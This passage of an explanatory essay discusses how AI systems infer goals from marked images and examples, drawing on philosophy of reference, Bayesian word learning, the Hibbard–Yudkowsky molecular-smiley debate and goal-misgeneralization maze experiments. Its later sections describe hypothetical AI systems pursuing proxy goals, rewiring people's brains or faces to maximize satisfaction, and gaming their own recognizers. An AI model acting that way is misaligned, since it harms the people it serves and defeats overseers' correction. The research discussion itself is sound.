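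|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's early account | the gesture, with intention choosing among the things it reaches | the sugar bowl |
| Kaplan's later account | the directing intention | the mug |
| Reimer's 1992 account | the gesture, together with the intention to indicate the object in the ring | the sugar bowl |
| Wettstein's account | the cues that the person seems to be using | the sugar bowl, unless other cues outweigh the ring |
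| King's account | the intention, if an attentive listener would recognize it | nothing |

Una Stojnić and colleagues describe almost the same accident with pointing. A speaker wants to say that Ann is happy, but her hand gets stuck and points at Sue. They think "she" clearly refers to Sue, because a listener can object that Sue isn't happy and the speaker cannot properly claim to have said that Ann is. Radulescu (2019), in *A Defence of Intentionalism about Demonstratives*, disagrees. He argues that the speaker can reply that her hand misfired, and that objecting that Sue isn't happy would be odd if everyone present already knew the speaker meant Ann. In his view, the speaker has failed to communicate but has still referred to Ann.

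These philosophers all ask what a speaker has said, and they test their answers by whether the statement sounds true. A robot's owner cares about getting the object they wanted. If the robot brings the sugar bowl, the owner may admit to having ringed it and still not want it. Kaplan allowed for this even in his early paper, where he remarked that the mischievous person who had switched the pictures would understand perfectly well what Kaplan meant to say. So one can hold both that the ring designates the sugar bowl and that a robot that knows about the slip should bring the mug. The intention view could therefore be right about goals even if Reimer is right about words.

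The robot needs evidence of the slip, though. A stray tail on the ring would be some evidence, and so would the words "fill this with coffee" beside it. But if the robot ignores a mark whenever it expected a different one, a person who actually wants coffee in the sugar bowl has no way to ask for it.

### Letting the audience see that one is showing something

In 1957, the British philosopher Paul Grice explained how communication can depend partly on the audience recognizing an intention. Suppose I show Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mr X's wife. Mr X would reach the same conclusion if he found the photograph by accident, so it makes little difference whether he recognizes my intention. If I draw the scene instead, his recognizing it is crucial, because he may take the drawing for a doodle unless he sees that I mean to tell him something. Grice concluded that I mean something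 by the drawing but not by showing the photograph. To mean something by an act, one must intend it to affect an audience, and intend this to happen through the audience's recognizing that intention.

A photograph used as a goal image depends on someone's intention, like the drawing in Grice's "Meaning". Mr X, in the same paper, can learn about his wife from a photograph that nobody meant him to see, because the camera recorded what happened. A robot that finds a photograph of a mug on a coaster can likewise learn that a mug once stood there, but it can't learn that anyone wants a mug there now unless somebody has shown it the photograph for that purpose.

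In another of Grice's examples, to get a greedy visitor to leave the room, I could throw a banknote out of the window or point to the door. Pointing works only if the visitor sees what I am trying to achieve, but the banknote works either way. A reward in reinforcement learning is like the banknote. Nair and colleagues' robot could earn its reward without recognizing that anyone had chosen the goal image.

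Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, who developed relevance theory, built on Grice. They distinguish an informative intention, to convey something, from a communicative intention, to let the audience know that one intends to convey it. Ostensive communication involves both. In one of their examples, Peter is sitting with Mary on a park bench and leans back, which lets her see an ice-cream seller, a stranger out for a stroll, and William, a dreadful bore they both know, who is heading their way. If Peter was only stretching, Mary has no reason to pick out any of them. If she sees that he leaned back to show her something, she can infer that he meant William, because William is the one he would have thought worth showing her.

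People who openly and deliberately ask for someone's attention imply that it will be worth the effort, so the audience may reject any interpretation that would make the gesture pointless. For example, a ring around the only mug in a photograph is hardly needed to show that there is a mug. The person more likely drew it to exclude the rest of the scene, or to point out something about the mug, such as a chip in its rim.

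*The nature of referential intentions* (Maden, 2020) describes the intention behind a pointing gesture as an intention to establish joint attention on a particular object. This answers the objection that the account is circular, since explaining reference by an intention to refer would explain little. The description also suits a ring drawn on an image, because the person wants the robot to attend to the same thing. But two people can attend to the same mug while one wants it washed and the other wants it thrown away, so the robot also has to infer what the person wants done with the object.

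### Inferring a goal from examples that someone chose

Psychologists have given this kind of inference a mathematical form. A learner starts with a set of hypotheses, each with a prior probability, which is how plausible it seemed before any examples. Each hypothesis h is a set of things, and |h| is the number of things in it. If the person draws n examples at random from the intended set, then

P(examples | h) = (1/|h|)^n

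as long as every example belongs to h, and zero otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies this likelihood by the prior to get the relative plausibility of each hypothesis afterwards. Smaller sets give higher likelihoods, and their advantage grows with every example. Researchers call this the size principle.

Suppose a house contains 1,000 vessels, including 100 mugs, 10 of which are red. A person wants the robot to gather things of a certain kind and shows it either one red mug or three.

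| Candidate goal | Number of things in the set | Likelihood of one red mug | Likelihood of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| red mugs | 10 | 1/10 | 1/1,000 |
| mugs | 100 | 1/100 | 1/1,000,000 |
| vessels | 1,000 | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000,000,000 |

Picking one red mug favours "red mugs" over "mugs" by 10 to 1, and picking three favours it by 1,000 to 1, because a person who wanted mugs of any colour would be very unlikely to pick three red ones by chance.

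The prior can outweigh a single example. Suppose the robot starts with odds of 50 to 1 that people want mugs in general rather than only red mugs. After one example of a red mug, the odds still favour "mugs" by 5 to 1. After two, they favour "red mugs" by 2 to 1, and after three, by 20 to 1.

Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) proposed that people learn words in roughly this way. They showed adults one or three examples of a new word, as in "This is a blicket", and asked which other objects it applied to. The 45 objects were vegetables, cars and dogs, and the model's prior came from judgments of how similar they were. Under the size principle, someone who has seen one Dalmatian called a blicket should still consider "dog" a plausible meaning, but someone who has seen three should strongly favor "Dalmatian". Other research on word learning and generalization has also found evidence of the size principle.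 A version of the model that took its possible meanings from WordNet, a lexical database of English, matched people's judgments in two experiments.

These results support the claim that people learn as if examples were chosen for them, but they are weaker support for any one model. As Perfors (2014) explains, the prior captures a learner's biases, and when people depart from a model's predictions, researchers can ask whether people's priors differ from the model's. Because researchers can revise the prior in this way, the theory can accommodate many different results.

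### When nobody chose the example

The formula holds only if the person drew the examples from the intended set. Suppose the robot picks objects off a shelf, and the person says yes or no to each. If the robot happens to pick three red mugs, the person says yes to all three whether the goal is "red mugs" or "mugs". The likelihoods are equal, so the robot should keep favouring "mugs" by 50 to 1. The same is true if the person chose the examples but had only red mugs within reach.

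Recognising a communicative intention can help a robot work out which feature of an example matters. A robot that sees someone drink from a red mug three mornings in a row learns something about that person's habits, or about which mug is nearest the kettle. If the person instead holds up three red mugs, one after another, and checks that the robot is watching, the robot has some reason to think that the colour matters.

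The assumption causes trouble with an ordinary goal image. The earlier photograph has eight features, and a goal that requires k of them accepts 2^(8−k) states. "A mug on a coaster" requires two, so it accepts 64 states, while the strictest goal requires all eight and accepts only the pictured state. If the person had drawn the photograph at random from the acceptable states, its likelihood would be 1/64 under "a mug on a coaster" and 1 under the strictest goal. From one picture, the size principle therefore favours an exact copy, including the lamp and the blind, over "a mug on a coaster" by 64 to 1.

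Few people would want the robot to copy the photograph exactly. The robot can avoid doing so with a prior that makes exact copies very unlikely, or by recognizing that the person photographed the table as it stood and never chose to have the lamp on. A ring around the mug helps the robot recognize this, because it separates what the person chose to show from what else the camera captured. But the robot still has to know that people use rings for this purpose.

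Frank, Goodman and Tenenbaum (2009) explicitly include the speaker's intention in their model of word learning. Their learner infers the most likely vocabulary from utterances and the objects present, assuming that speakers talk about objects they intend to refer to. To keep the problem manageable, they treated that intention as a choice of one or more objects and set aside which aspect of an object a word names, which is much of what needs to be settled for a marked image.

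### How much the robot must know about the person

A learner's inference about someone's intention can be no better than its model of that person. Suppose the owner of the robot with the 50 to 1 prior collects red things and is as likely to want red mugs as mugs in general. After one red mug, a learner that knew this would favour "red mugs" by 10 to 1. The robot favours "mugs" by 5 to 1 because it has reasoned correctly from a false belief about its owner.

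Defenders of the view reply that what fixes a goal is separate from how people learn what it is. Radulescu imagines a philosophy teacher, Julia, who believes that things made of natural materials are more than collections of atoms but is undecided about artificial ones. She waves towards one wooden chair among many plastic ones and says, "That is more than the sum of its atoms." Graduate students who know her views can tell which chair she means, but new students can't. Julia did the same thing in both cases and didn't consider who was listening, so Radulescu concludes that she referred to the wooden chair both times.

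King would deny that Julia referred to anything when her audience was the new students, just as he denies it of a speaker who waves towards a crowded beach and says, "She is athletic." The disagreement matters less for a robot than it might seem, since both sides accept that Julia had a particular chair in mind and that a stranger couldn't have known which. A new robot may need to ask which object a careless ring is meant to mark, though one that has worked with the person for years may not.

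One objection to this view is that it seems to let people mean anything by anything, as Humpty Dumpty claims to in *Through the Looking-Glass*. In one version, a speaker raps on a table while thinking of a bicycle and says, "This is a nice ride." Radulescu accepts that the speaker may have referred to the bicycle, but adds that a speaker who misled the listener in this way would be to blame. Likewise, an owner who circles a mug in an image but means the kettle has specified the wrong thing in any sense useful to a robot, and it would be unfair to call the robot misaligned for bringing the mug. Those who think that meaning depends on shared practice, as Wittgenstein did, would say that the owner never specified the kettle.

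### Intentions that run out

A person may also have no settled intention about the case that comes up. Someone might circle a white china mug in an image and ask a robot for another like it. The robot finds an enamel camping mug, a measuring jug with a handle and a china mug with a hairline crack. The person has probably never considered whether any of these would do.

A speaker's intentions can also conflict. In an example from Susanna Siegel, a salesman reaches into a display case and puts his hand on a blue silk tie. Through the glass top he sees another salesman's hand on a red silk tie, mistakes the hand for his own, and tells a customer, "This one is red." He means both the tie he is touching and the tie he sees, which he believes are the same tie. To resolve the conflict, Radulescu looks at what the salesman is trying to do. If the customer wants something red and doesn't mind the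 fabric, the tie the salesman sees matters more to his plan. If the customer wants silk and doesn't mind the colour, the tie he is touching matters more. If the customer wants red silk, both matter equally, and the salesman has referred to neither.

The same reply helps with the mugs. If the person wants something for a guest to drink coffee from, the enamel mug will do and the cracked one may not, although the person had thought about neither. But a purpose can also leave cases undecided. If the person was choosing mugs for a shelf and had no further standard in mind, there may be no fact about whether the enamel mug belongs there. A defender of the view can accept this and say that the goal is vague in exactly those cases. The robot would then be wrong to treat its best guess as the person's wish, and asking might lead the person to form a new intention.

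Quine's doubts about "gavagai" apply equally to what a person has in mind when drawing a ring around a rabbit. Radulescu doesn't try to explain how thoughts come to be about particular things, and assumes only that language isn't what makes them so. The intention view therefore moves part of the problem from the picture to the mind of the person who marked it. This still helps an engineer, because people's purposes rule out many goals that a picture leaves open.

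### Understanding a goal without pursuing it

A robot could know exactly what its owner meant and still do something else. The person who swapped Kaplan's pictures knew what Kaplan meant to say but had no interest in helping him say it. Grice required that recognizing the speaker's intention give the audience a reason to respond, but the greedy visitor in his example can understand why his host is pointing and still stay in his chair.

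Defenders of the view can answer that it is meant to explain which goal a mark specifies, and that getting a machine to pursue that goal is a separate problem. Designers might try to solve that problem by training a system to act on its best estimate of what the person intended. But they would have to judge its success by something observable, such as the person's approval, and approval is also consistent with more than one goal.

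## The view that the learner's own biases decide

Approval, pictures, labels and marks all fit many goals, yet a trained machine ends up acting on one goal. On the view that the learner's biases decide, examples only rule out some goals, and the machine's inductive bias selects among those that remain. The view concerns what causes a machine to take a particular goal from a marked image, so someone can accept it and still think that the person's intention determines which goal the machine should have taken. The best-known argument for the view came out of a dispute about smiling faces.

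### Hibbard's proposal and the molecular smiley face

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, wanted to make very intelligent machines safe by giving them the right emotions. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) rejected fixed rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because rules are ambiguous and he feared "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He proposed that simple machines should first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more powerful machines as their values, so that human happiness would reinforce whatever behaviour produced it. Hibbard recognized that a machine that maximized average happiness might raise the average by letting unhappy people die, so he took as his model a mother who values each of her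 children.

The plan resembles the classifier-based reward that Singh and colleagues later used for a mug and a coaster. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the risks of AI, had already described how such a plan might fail. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he suggested that an AI trained to make humans smile might end up with the goal of covering the solar system in tiny smiley faces. In 2006 he circulated a draft chapter that used this example against Hibbard. Suppose a network learns to tell smiling faces from frowning ones. If it also counts a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile, a superintelligence with that network as its values could best satisfy them by filling the galaxy with molecule-sized smileys.

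Hibbard (2006) objected on a public mailing list, in a message headed *Re: Two draft papers*. He wrote that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build recognition of human expressions more accurate than any person's, and that this recognition would "certainly not be fooled" by molecular smileys. He added that he had dropped the fixed classifier in 2004. In his newer design, one learning process keeps updating its recognition of people and their happiness, and earns reward when people agree with it. A second process learns behaviour that makes people happy, as judged by the first.

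Yudkowsky (2006) answered the next day that no separate AI reads the code and checks it for mistakes, because the AI is the code. Even a network the size of a galaxy could learn the same wrong boundary from the same pictures. While the AI is weak, it can't make molecular smileys, so its trainers never get to label one "not a smile". Once it can make them, it can make so many that they outweigh the trainers' frowns.

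Hibbard asked whether this was supposed to be a failure of intelligence or of friendliness. On a web page summarizing his side, *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he argued that the scenario contradicts itself because it requires an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not to tell a smiley from a human face.

Yudkowsky replied that telling two pictures apart is different from sorting them as someone wants. Any computer can tell a smiley from a face by comparing the pixels, but to sort them into smiles and non-smiles it needs a standard, which the pixels don't supply. He illustrated this with a network that was supposed to detect tanks in photographs but learned to detect cloudy weather, because the tanks had appeared only on cloudy days. An engineer who wanted a cloud detector could have used the same photographs and labels and been dismayed to get a tank detector.

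Hibbard then gave the reply that is still the main one. He argued that people broadly agree about how to sort things and rely on this agreement whenever they talk. A sufficiently intelligent machine will learn to sort things as people do if it is rewarded for agreeing with them. Almost everyone agrees that a molecular smiley isn't a human being, so the machine will too.

### The answer in "Magical Categories"

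*Magical Categories* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes an AI that learns from three pictures of smiles, labelled as positive, and from pictures of frowns, cats, a boat and a car, labelled as negative. After becoming a superintelligence, it meets galaxies, tiny factories and molecular smileys. A rule that counts the molecular smileys as smiles and a rule that excludes them both fit all the training labels. How the AI generalizes determines which rule it uses, but the correct rule is the one that matches what the person wants.

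Yudkowsky thought the right answer seemed obvious to Hibbard because Hibbard knew what he wanted the machine to do. Someone sorting works of art might find it just as obvious that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although her face is only painted. People form a category such as "smile" for a purpose, and they use that purpose to decide unusual cases. They do this without noticing, so they underestimate how much a learner would have to pick up from the examples.

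Some of what the learner needs may not be in the examples. Yudkowsky mentions Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to end her life support. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine what to do in her case, because nobody then was on life support and the people labelling the pictures would never have had to think about it. The person who circled a white china mug and had no view about enamel ones is in a similar position to those labellers.

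The essay also tells a more detailed version of the tank story, in which US Army researchers train the network on 100 photographs, test it successfully on another 100, and hand it to the Pentagon, where it does no better than chance. Yudkowsky said he had never found an original source, and nobody has found one since. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects versions in which the network picks up the weather, the angle of the shadows or how the film was developed, and concludes that the event probably never happened. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin offered an explanation in an email quoted in *machine learning and unintended consequences*. He recalled attending a talk in Los Angeles, about half a century earlier, on a network that detected tanks, and suggesting afterwards that it might only be telling a sunny day from a cloudy one. The story is a useful illustration, but it isn't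 evidence that networks usually fail this way.

### Counting the ways to sort pictures

Yudkowsky supports the argument with a count. A picture 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels. If each pixel is either black or white, there are 2^65,536 possible pictures, a number with 19,729 digits. A way of sorting pictures into smiles and non-smiles gives each possible picture a yes or a no, so there are 2^(2^65,536) ways of sorting them. Each labelled picture rules out half of the remaining ways, so a person would have to label every possible picture to get down to one by labels alone.

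Pictures two pixels wide and two high make the point on a scale that one can check. There are 16 of them, and 2^16 = 65,536 ways to sort them. Suppose a teacher labels five:

| Black pixels | Label |
|---|---|
| none | no |
| bottom left | no |
| both in the top row | yes |
| both in the top row, and bottom left | yes |
| all four | yes |

This leaves 11 pictures unlabeled and 2^11 = 2,048 ways of sorting them that fit the existing labels. Each of the 11 is a yes in exactly half of those ways.

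Suppose one learner can use only the number of black pixels. The examples cover every number from zero to four, so the only rule that fits is to answer yes to two or more. Another learner can use only the top row, and has learned to answer yes when that row is black and no when it is white. Neither has made a mistake so far. But if the teacher shows them a picture in which only the bottom row is black, the learner that counts pixels answers yes and the one that uses the top row answers no.

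The count therefore proves that labels can't pick out a generalization without some preference in the learner, but not that this preference is likely to be bad. A learner that chose at random among all the ways of sorting that fit the labeled examples would sort about half of new pictures correctly, however many examples it had seen. Image classifiers do far better, so they are not choosing at random.

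In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard image networks can memorize labels assigned at random. When trained on the true labels, the same networks find rules that also work on new pictures, even though they are able to learn arbitrary ones. This seems to be partly because they are biased toward simple rules. Seven yes-or-no inputs allow 2^128 possible functions, about 3.4 × 10^38, and most of them have no pattern. Chris Mingard and colleagues reported in 2025 that networks with random weights compute the simple ones exponentially more often than the complex ones.

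Whether this bias helps depends on whether the category people want is also simple for the network. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) quotes a 2011 passage in which Yudkowsky doubted this. He wrote that even after a million training pictures, the simplest boundary around the positive ones might not exclude every molecular smiley an AI could engineer.

### Divisions in the world

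Good learners may share our biases because they have to deal with the same world. Quine made this argument about people and animals in his 1969 essay "Natural Kinds". All induction depends on a sense of which things are alike, and natural selection favoured creatures whose sense of likeness led to true predictions. Engineers similarly keep the networks that predict well on new data.

The American philosopher David Lewis (1941–2001) went further, holding that some divisions belong to the world itself and help to fix what people mean. In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), he noted that any collection of things, however odd, corresponds to some property. Only a few properties make things really resemble each other and appear in the laws of nature, and Lewis called these natural. Perfectly natural properties are the ones physics looks for, such as mass and charge. Other properties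 are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of the perfectly natural ones.

Lewis thought that the best interpretation of a person combines a good fit to what the person says and does with meanings that are as natural as possible. He called natural properties more "eligible" to be meant. On this view, Wittgenstein's pupil, who wrote 1004 after 1000, misunderstood the instruction because "add 2" is a more eligible meaning than the rule the pupil followed.

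Hilary Putnam, another American philosopher, had argued that people can't rule out strange interpretations by adding conditions, because the words that state a condition can also be interpreted strangely. Lewis replied in 1984 that his condition doesn't depend on anyone stating it, and that an interpretation has to assign natural properties even if the speaker has never heard of them.

For a ring around a mug, this rules out goals such as "a mug until Friday and a spoon after that". It helps much less with goals a robot might plausibly confuse, such as a mug, a red mug or a drinking vessel. For the smiley faces, it may even favour the wrong answer. Two dots and a curve can be defined briefly by shape, but defining a happy person's smile requires reference to muscles, nerves and minds. If only the length of the definition mattered, the category that includes molecular smileys might well be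 more eligible.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed a version of the idea that doesn't depend on the vocabulary of physics. According to his natural abstraction hypothesis, most of what happens inside a physical system makes no difference far away, and a short summary captures what does. To predict how a tank of gas will affect its surroundings, one needs to know its temperature and pressure, but not the position of each molecule. Wentworth conjectures that human concepts are mostly summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of learners would arrive at the same ones.

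In 2025 Wentworth and David Lorell proved a result that supports part of this. Two agents make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them by different hidden variables. One agent uses a variable M such that, once M is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂. The other uses a variable R that can be worked out from either X₁ or X₂ alone. Then M determines R, because X₁ and X₂ are independent once M is fixed, and a quantity that can be worked out from either of two independent things cannot vary. If each agent's variable has both properties, each determines the other, so the agents have the same concept under different names. A coin's bias is nearly such a variable when X₁ and X₂ are two long runs of its tosses.

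The theorem applies only where such a variable exists, and nobody has shown that "mug" or "smile" is one. It also covers only which concepts learners will have, not which of them a learner will use as its goal. A mug is a drinking vessel, a piece of fired clay and something a shop can sell. A robot could have all of these concepts, as people do, and still choose the wrong one as its goal when shown a picture of a mug.

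### Do networks and people form the same concepts?

Researchers can test for convergence by checking whether two systems treat the same things as similar. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT compared 78 vision models and found that the models that did well on more tasks were also more similar to each other. They then compared vision models given pictures with language models given the captions. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, but the highest score was about 0.16, on a scale where 1 means that both models give every item the same nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether that counts as strong agreement.

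Some of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. Fabian Gröger and colleagues reported in 2026 that larger networks score higher on similarity merely because they are larger. After they corrected for this, most of the similarity in overall structure disappeared, though different networks still tended to place the same items close together.

Text encoders, which turn passages of text into lists of numbers, agree much more closely. In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues trained a system to translate one encoder's lists into another's without showing it the same passage encoded by both. The translated lists reached a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the true ones, where 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. This would hardly be possible unless the encoders arranged passages in similar ways.

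Other studies compare models with people. Changde Du and colleagues (2025) gave language and multimodal models sets of three objects and had them pick the odd one out, collecting 4.7 million judgments about 1,854 objects. The models' choices could be explained by 66 dimensions, many of which people would recognize, such as whether something is an animal or food. Florian Mahner and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of task to compare people with an image-recognition network. People's choices depended mainly on what the objects were, while the network's depended more on how they looked. A person and a network can therefore agree that a mug goes with a cup rather than a shoe, but disagree about a candle shaped like a mug.

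All these systems learned from photographs that people took or text that people wrote. They could agree because the divisions exist in the world, as Lewis and Wentworth would expect, or because they copied divisions that people had already made. The source of the agreement hardly matters to someone giving a robot a marked photograph of a kitchen, but it would matter for a machine in a situation that no person has ever described, as in Yudkowsky's example of molecular smileys.

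Today's models get the essay's own example right. When critics asked a language model about the molecular smileys, it classified them as a person would. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because people have discussed the example online for years and models have probably been trained on those discussions. But current models also sort newly invented cases sensibly, which is hard to reconcile with the essay's pessimism about learning from examples.

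Later work has also weakened the essay's comparison with chess. Yudkowsky likened Hibbard's plan to training a network on winning and losing sequences of moves and expecting it to play well, an idea he said had failed in the 1950s. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind trained a network on positions from 10 million games, evaluated by an existing chess program, and it reached grandmaster strength without searching ahead.

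### Knowing what people mean and pursuing it

Defenders of Yudkowsky respond that a machine can know how people would classify a case without caring. Yudkowsky said in 2006 that a superintelligence could of course tell a molecular smiley from a human smile. Such a machine might predict its makers' horror perfectly and still go on making smileys, because its predictions about people don't determine how it ranks outcomes. On this account, we can't determine a model's goal from its correct answer about smileys, because the answer only shows what the model knows.

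The reply is that Hibbard wanted to train the recognizer first and then use it as the AI's values, rather than rely on what a finished AI happened to know. Yudkowsky attacked that step in his 2008 essay, where he described the real difficulty as conveying the boundaries of a category like "good" through examples. If networks can learn such boundaries better than he expected, engineers have a better reward to use. That counts against the essay, even if it doesn't affect his other reasons for worry.

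How much this matters depends on how the AI uses the recognizer. A classifier may do well on pictures people take but badly on pictures a machine designs to get a high score. In 2015, Anh Nguyen and colleagues produced images that looked like static or abstract patterns to people but a leading network assigned to familiar categories with over 99 per cent confidence. A powerful AI that searched for whatever its recognizer rated highest might find physical equivalents of such images.

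Critics answer that a system need not search for the highest score. Image generators produce ordinary human faces because they learn what faces are usually like, and an AI could similarly keep to the kinds of plans people make. This protection works best when the task is familiar. If someone asks for a result that nobody has achieved before, the AI has to go beyond the plans it learned from, and it again relies on how its training generalizes.

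Loosemore took Hibbard's side for another reason. He suggested adding code that compares the AI's plans with what its programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had considered this, and objected that an AI told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore asked why it would do that without first consulting them, as instructed. He added that an intelligent system would know its own reasoning was fallible, and would treat the programmers' protests as a sign that it had made a mistake. This is a good answer if the AI has learned what the programmers meant by "consult the programmers". But that is one more category for it to learn, and an AI that had instead learned to obtain their signature, for example, would consult them in a way that gave no protection.

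Hibbard gave up his 2001 proposal for a different reason. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he wrote that the AI would get more reward by altering people to make them easier to satisfy, and that this made the argument about smiley faces "moot". Yudkowsky's essay ends with a similar case, in which an AI that recognizes human smiles perfectly wires people's faces into permanent smiles. Better recognition would not prevent either outcome, because in both cases the AI has correctly learned a category that does not quite match what people wanted.

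A robot can also understand one goal and pursue another simply because different components handle understanding and action. A vision-language model may correctly explain that the ring in a photograph is around the mug, while a separate policy that has learned to follow colour moves the arm towards something else. The robot's owner could not discover this by questioning the model.

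## Which visible features trained agents take as the goal

If questioning a robot doesn't reveal its goal, its owner can still change the scene and watch what it does. A cue-conflict test does this systematically. For instance, if the mug was always the only red object in training, researchers can offer the robot a blue mug and a red bowl and see which it takes. The test works only if the robot can see both objects and could reach either. The best-known experiment turned out to have a problem with visibility.

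### The yellow line and the yellow gem

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play simple video games from pixels alone. In one game, a mouse earned a reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line, placed at random in a maze that changed from level to level. The researchers then replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red line. The mouse took the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem).

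In two other games, agents could learn to seek either an object or its usual location. One agent was trained on run-and-jump levels where a coin always lay at the right-hand end. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. It picked up the coin somewhat more often than an agent that couldn't see it would have done by accident, so the coin still influenced it slightly. Another agent, trained in mazes with cheese in the top right corner, went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. It still relied on the location even when the cheese's position had varied within a small region near the corner during training.

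The coin had always been beside a wall, so the first agent might have been heading for the wall rather than going right. The researchers needed further experiments to show that "go right" was the better description, because a cue-conflict test can distinguish only between features that its designers thought to separate.

Langosco and colleagues count the mouse's choice of the gem as goal misgeneralization only if its designer wanted lines. If the designer had wanted yellow things, the same choice would have been correct generalization. This fits the view that the designer's intention determines the goal, because neither the mouse's behaviour nor its training makes either choice a mistake.

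### What the mouse could see

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in the maze experiment. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels but shrinks the picture to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it, so each square in the largest mazes is only two or three pixels wide. In a sample of 100 levels, this shrinking erased the line in about half and the gem in only about 20%. The agent often took the gem when no line was visible.

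By a rough calculation, a mouse with no preference would reach the gem in 65% of mazes. This assumes that the two objects vanish independently and that the mouse goes to whichever one it can see, or to either at random if it sees both or neither. The reported 89% is well above 65%, so the flaw weakens the result but does not fully account for it.

To remove the flaw, Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler game. The maze was always 5 by 5 squares, with both objects visible and no dead ends, so the agent never had to cross one object to reach the other. They also redrew the lines and gems in pure colours, because the original yellow line and yellow gem differed slightly in shade. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, and they trained more than 1,000. The first agent preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment.

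The researchers trained 100 agents in each condition, varying only the random seed, which determined the network's starting weights and the mazes it trained on. Each agent then played 1,000 new mazes. A trained agent usually reached an object in about 4 steps, while one moving at random took 96, so the researchers could distinguish an agent with an unexpected goal from one that was lost.

An agent heading for one object sometimes steps on the other by accident. To measure how often this happens, the researchers paired a yellow line with an invisible object. The agent stepped on the invisible object first about 20% of the time, so they counted reaching an object first in 80% of mazes as a full preference for it.

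### Shape, colour or colour channel

Most of the first 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference and still moved through the maze competently. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line over the gem, while others still chose the gem. A researcher who ran only the green test on a few of these agents might have concluded that they cared about shape.

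The explanation lies in how the agents receive colour. An image reaches the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, called channels. Yellow is red and green together. On a black background the objects look like this:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | bright | bright | dark |
| Yellow gem | bright | bright | dark |
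| Red line | bright | dark | dark |
| Green line | dark | bright | dark |
| Blue line | dark | dark | bright |

During training, an agent could find the yellow line through either the red channel or the green one. An agent that learned to use only the red channel can't detect the green line, so it goes to the gem. An agent that uses only the green channel can detect the green line but not the red one, so it may appear to follow shape in one test and colour in the other, although it uses the same channel in both.

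Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this explanation on 100 new agents trained against black backgrounds. They first offered each agent a green line and a red line of the same shape to see which colour channel it favoured. The agents split roughly evenly. In a regression, this preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the agents' choices between the yellow gem and the red line (R² = 0.56).

The relationship was weaker than expected, and the table suggests one reason. The yellow gem and the green line are equally bright in the green channel, so an agent that consistently prefers the green line must also be responding to something about its form. One agent preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem, as if it ranked being a line above being green.

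Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected agents trained on a red line against a black background to agree with each other, because the line appears in only one color channel. But when offered a yellow line and a red gem, 100 such agents split about evenly between the two. The split remains unexplained. Some agents may have learned to look for red without green, which would rule out the yellow line, but nobody has tested this.

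The largest group contained 512 agents trained to reach a white line, which is bright in all three color channels. Only one of them strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while still navigating well. Another did worse than random movement when both available lines were pure red, green or blue. Two did not prefer the original white line to a yellow one, apparently because they ignored the blue channel.

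These agents resemble Wittgenstein's pupil, who continued a number series correctly up to 1000 and then departed from what the teacher meant. They were trained in the same way but behaved differently from one another in situations that training had not covered. The result also supports the view that a learner's biases decide its goal. That view usually attributes the bias to the type of network, but all these agents had the same type, and chance decided which of them would go for the gem. Lewis would hardly have expected a sensible interpreter to find the category "bright in the green channel", but the format of the agents' pictures made it available to them.

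### When shape wins

A newer maze study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026), reached a different result about shape, which on average influenced agents' choices more than colour. Brown and Young trained agents to reach objects that combined one of three colours with one of four shapes, then offered them 276 pairings of objects, including some with new colours and shapes. The agents saw 8 by 8 mazes at 128 by 128 pixels, so shapes were much easier to make out than in the original maze experiment.

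The average hides large differences between shapes. Brown and Young summarized what their agents had learned with a table K of similarities between features. In their model, an agent that starts with no preferences and learns to value a goal g will also value another object x, in the proportion

v(x) / v(g) = xᵀKg / gᵀKg

where x and g are lists of ones and zeros that mark each object's colour and shape. With the similarities they fitted, the results for two red goals work out as follows:

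| Object in training | Value of a blue object of the same shape | Value of a red ring |
|---|---|---|
| red cross | 63% of the goal's value | 25% |
| red diamond | 42% | 47% |

An agent trained on a red cross is predicted to choose a blue cross over a red ring, while one trained on a red diamond is predicted to slightly prefer the red ring to a blue diamond. The agents broadly matched these predictions, with the red-cross agent following shape and the red-diamond agent following colour. A network's tendency to follow shape is therefore not enough to predict which feature it will follow for a particular picture.

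Earlier training also affected what the agents valued. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross continued to value blue things and diamonds. An agent trained on a red diamond before the red cross came to value red even more, and valued crosses much less than an agent trained on the red cross alone. The two agents will therefore generalize differently from the same red cross.

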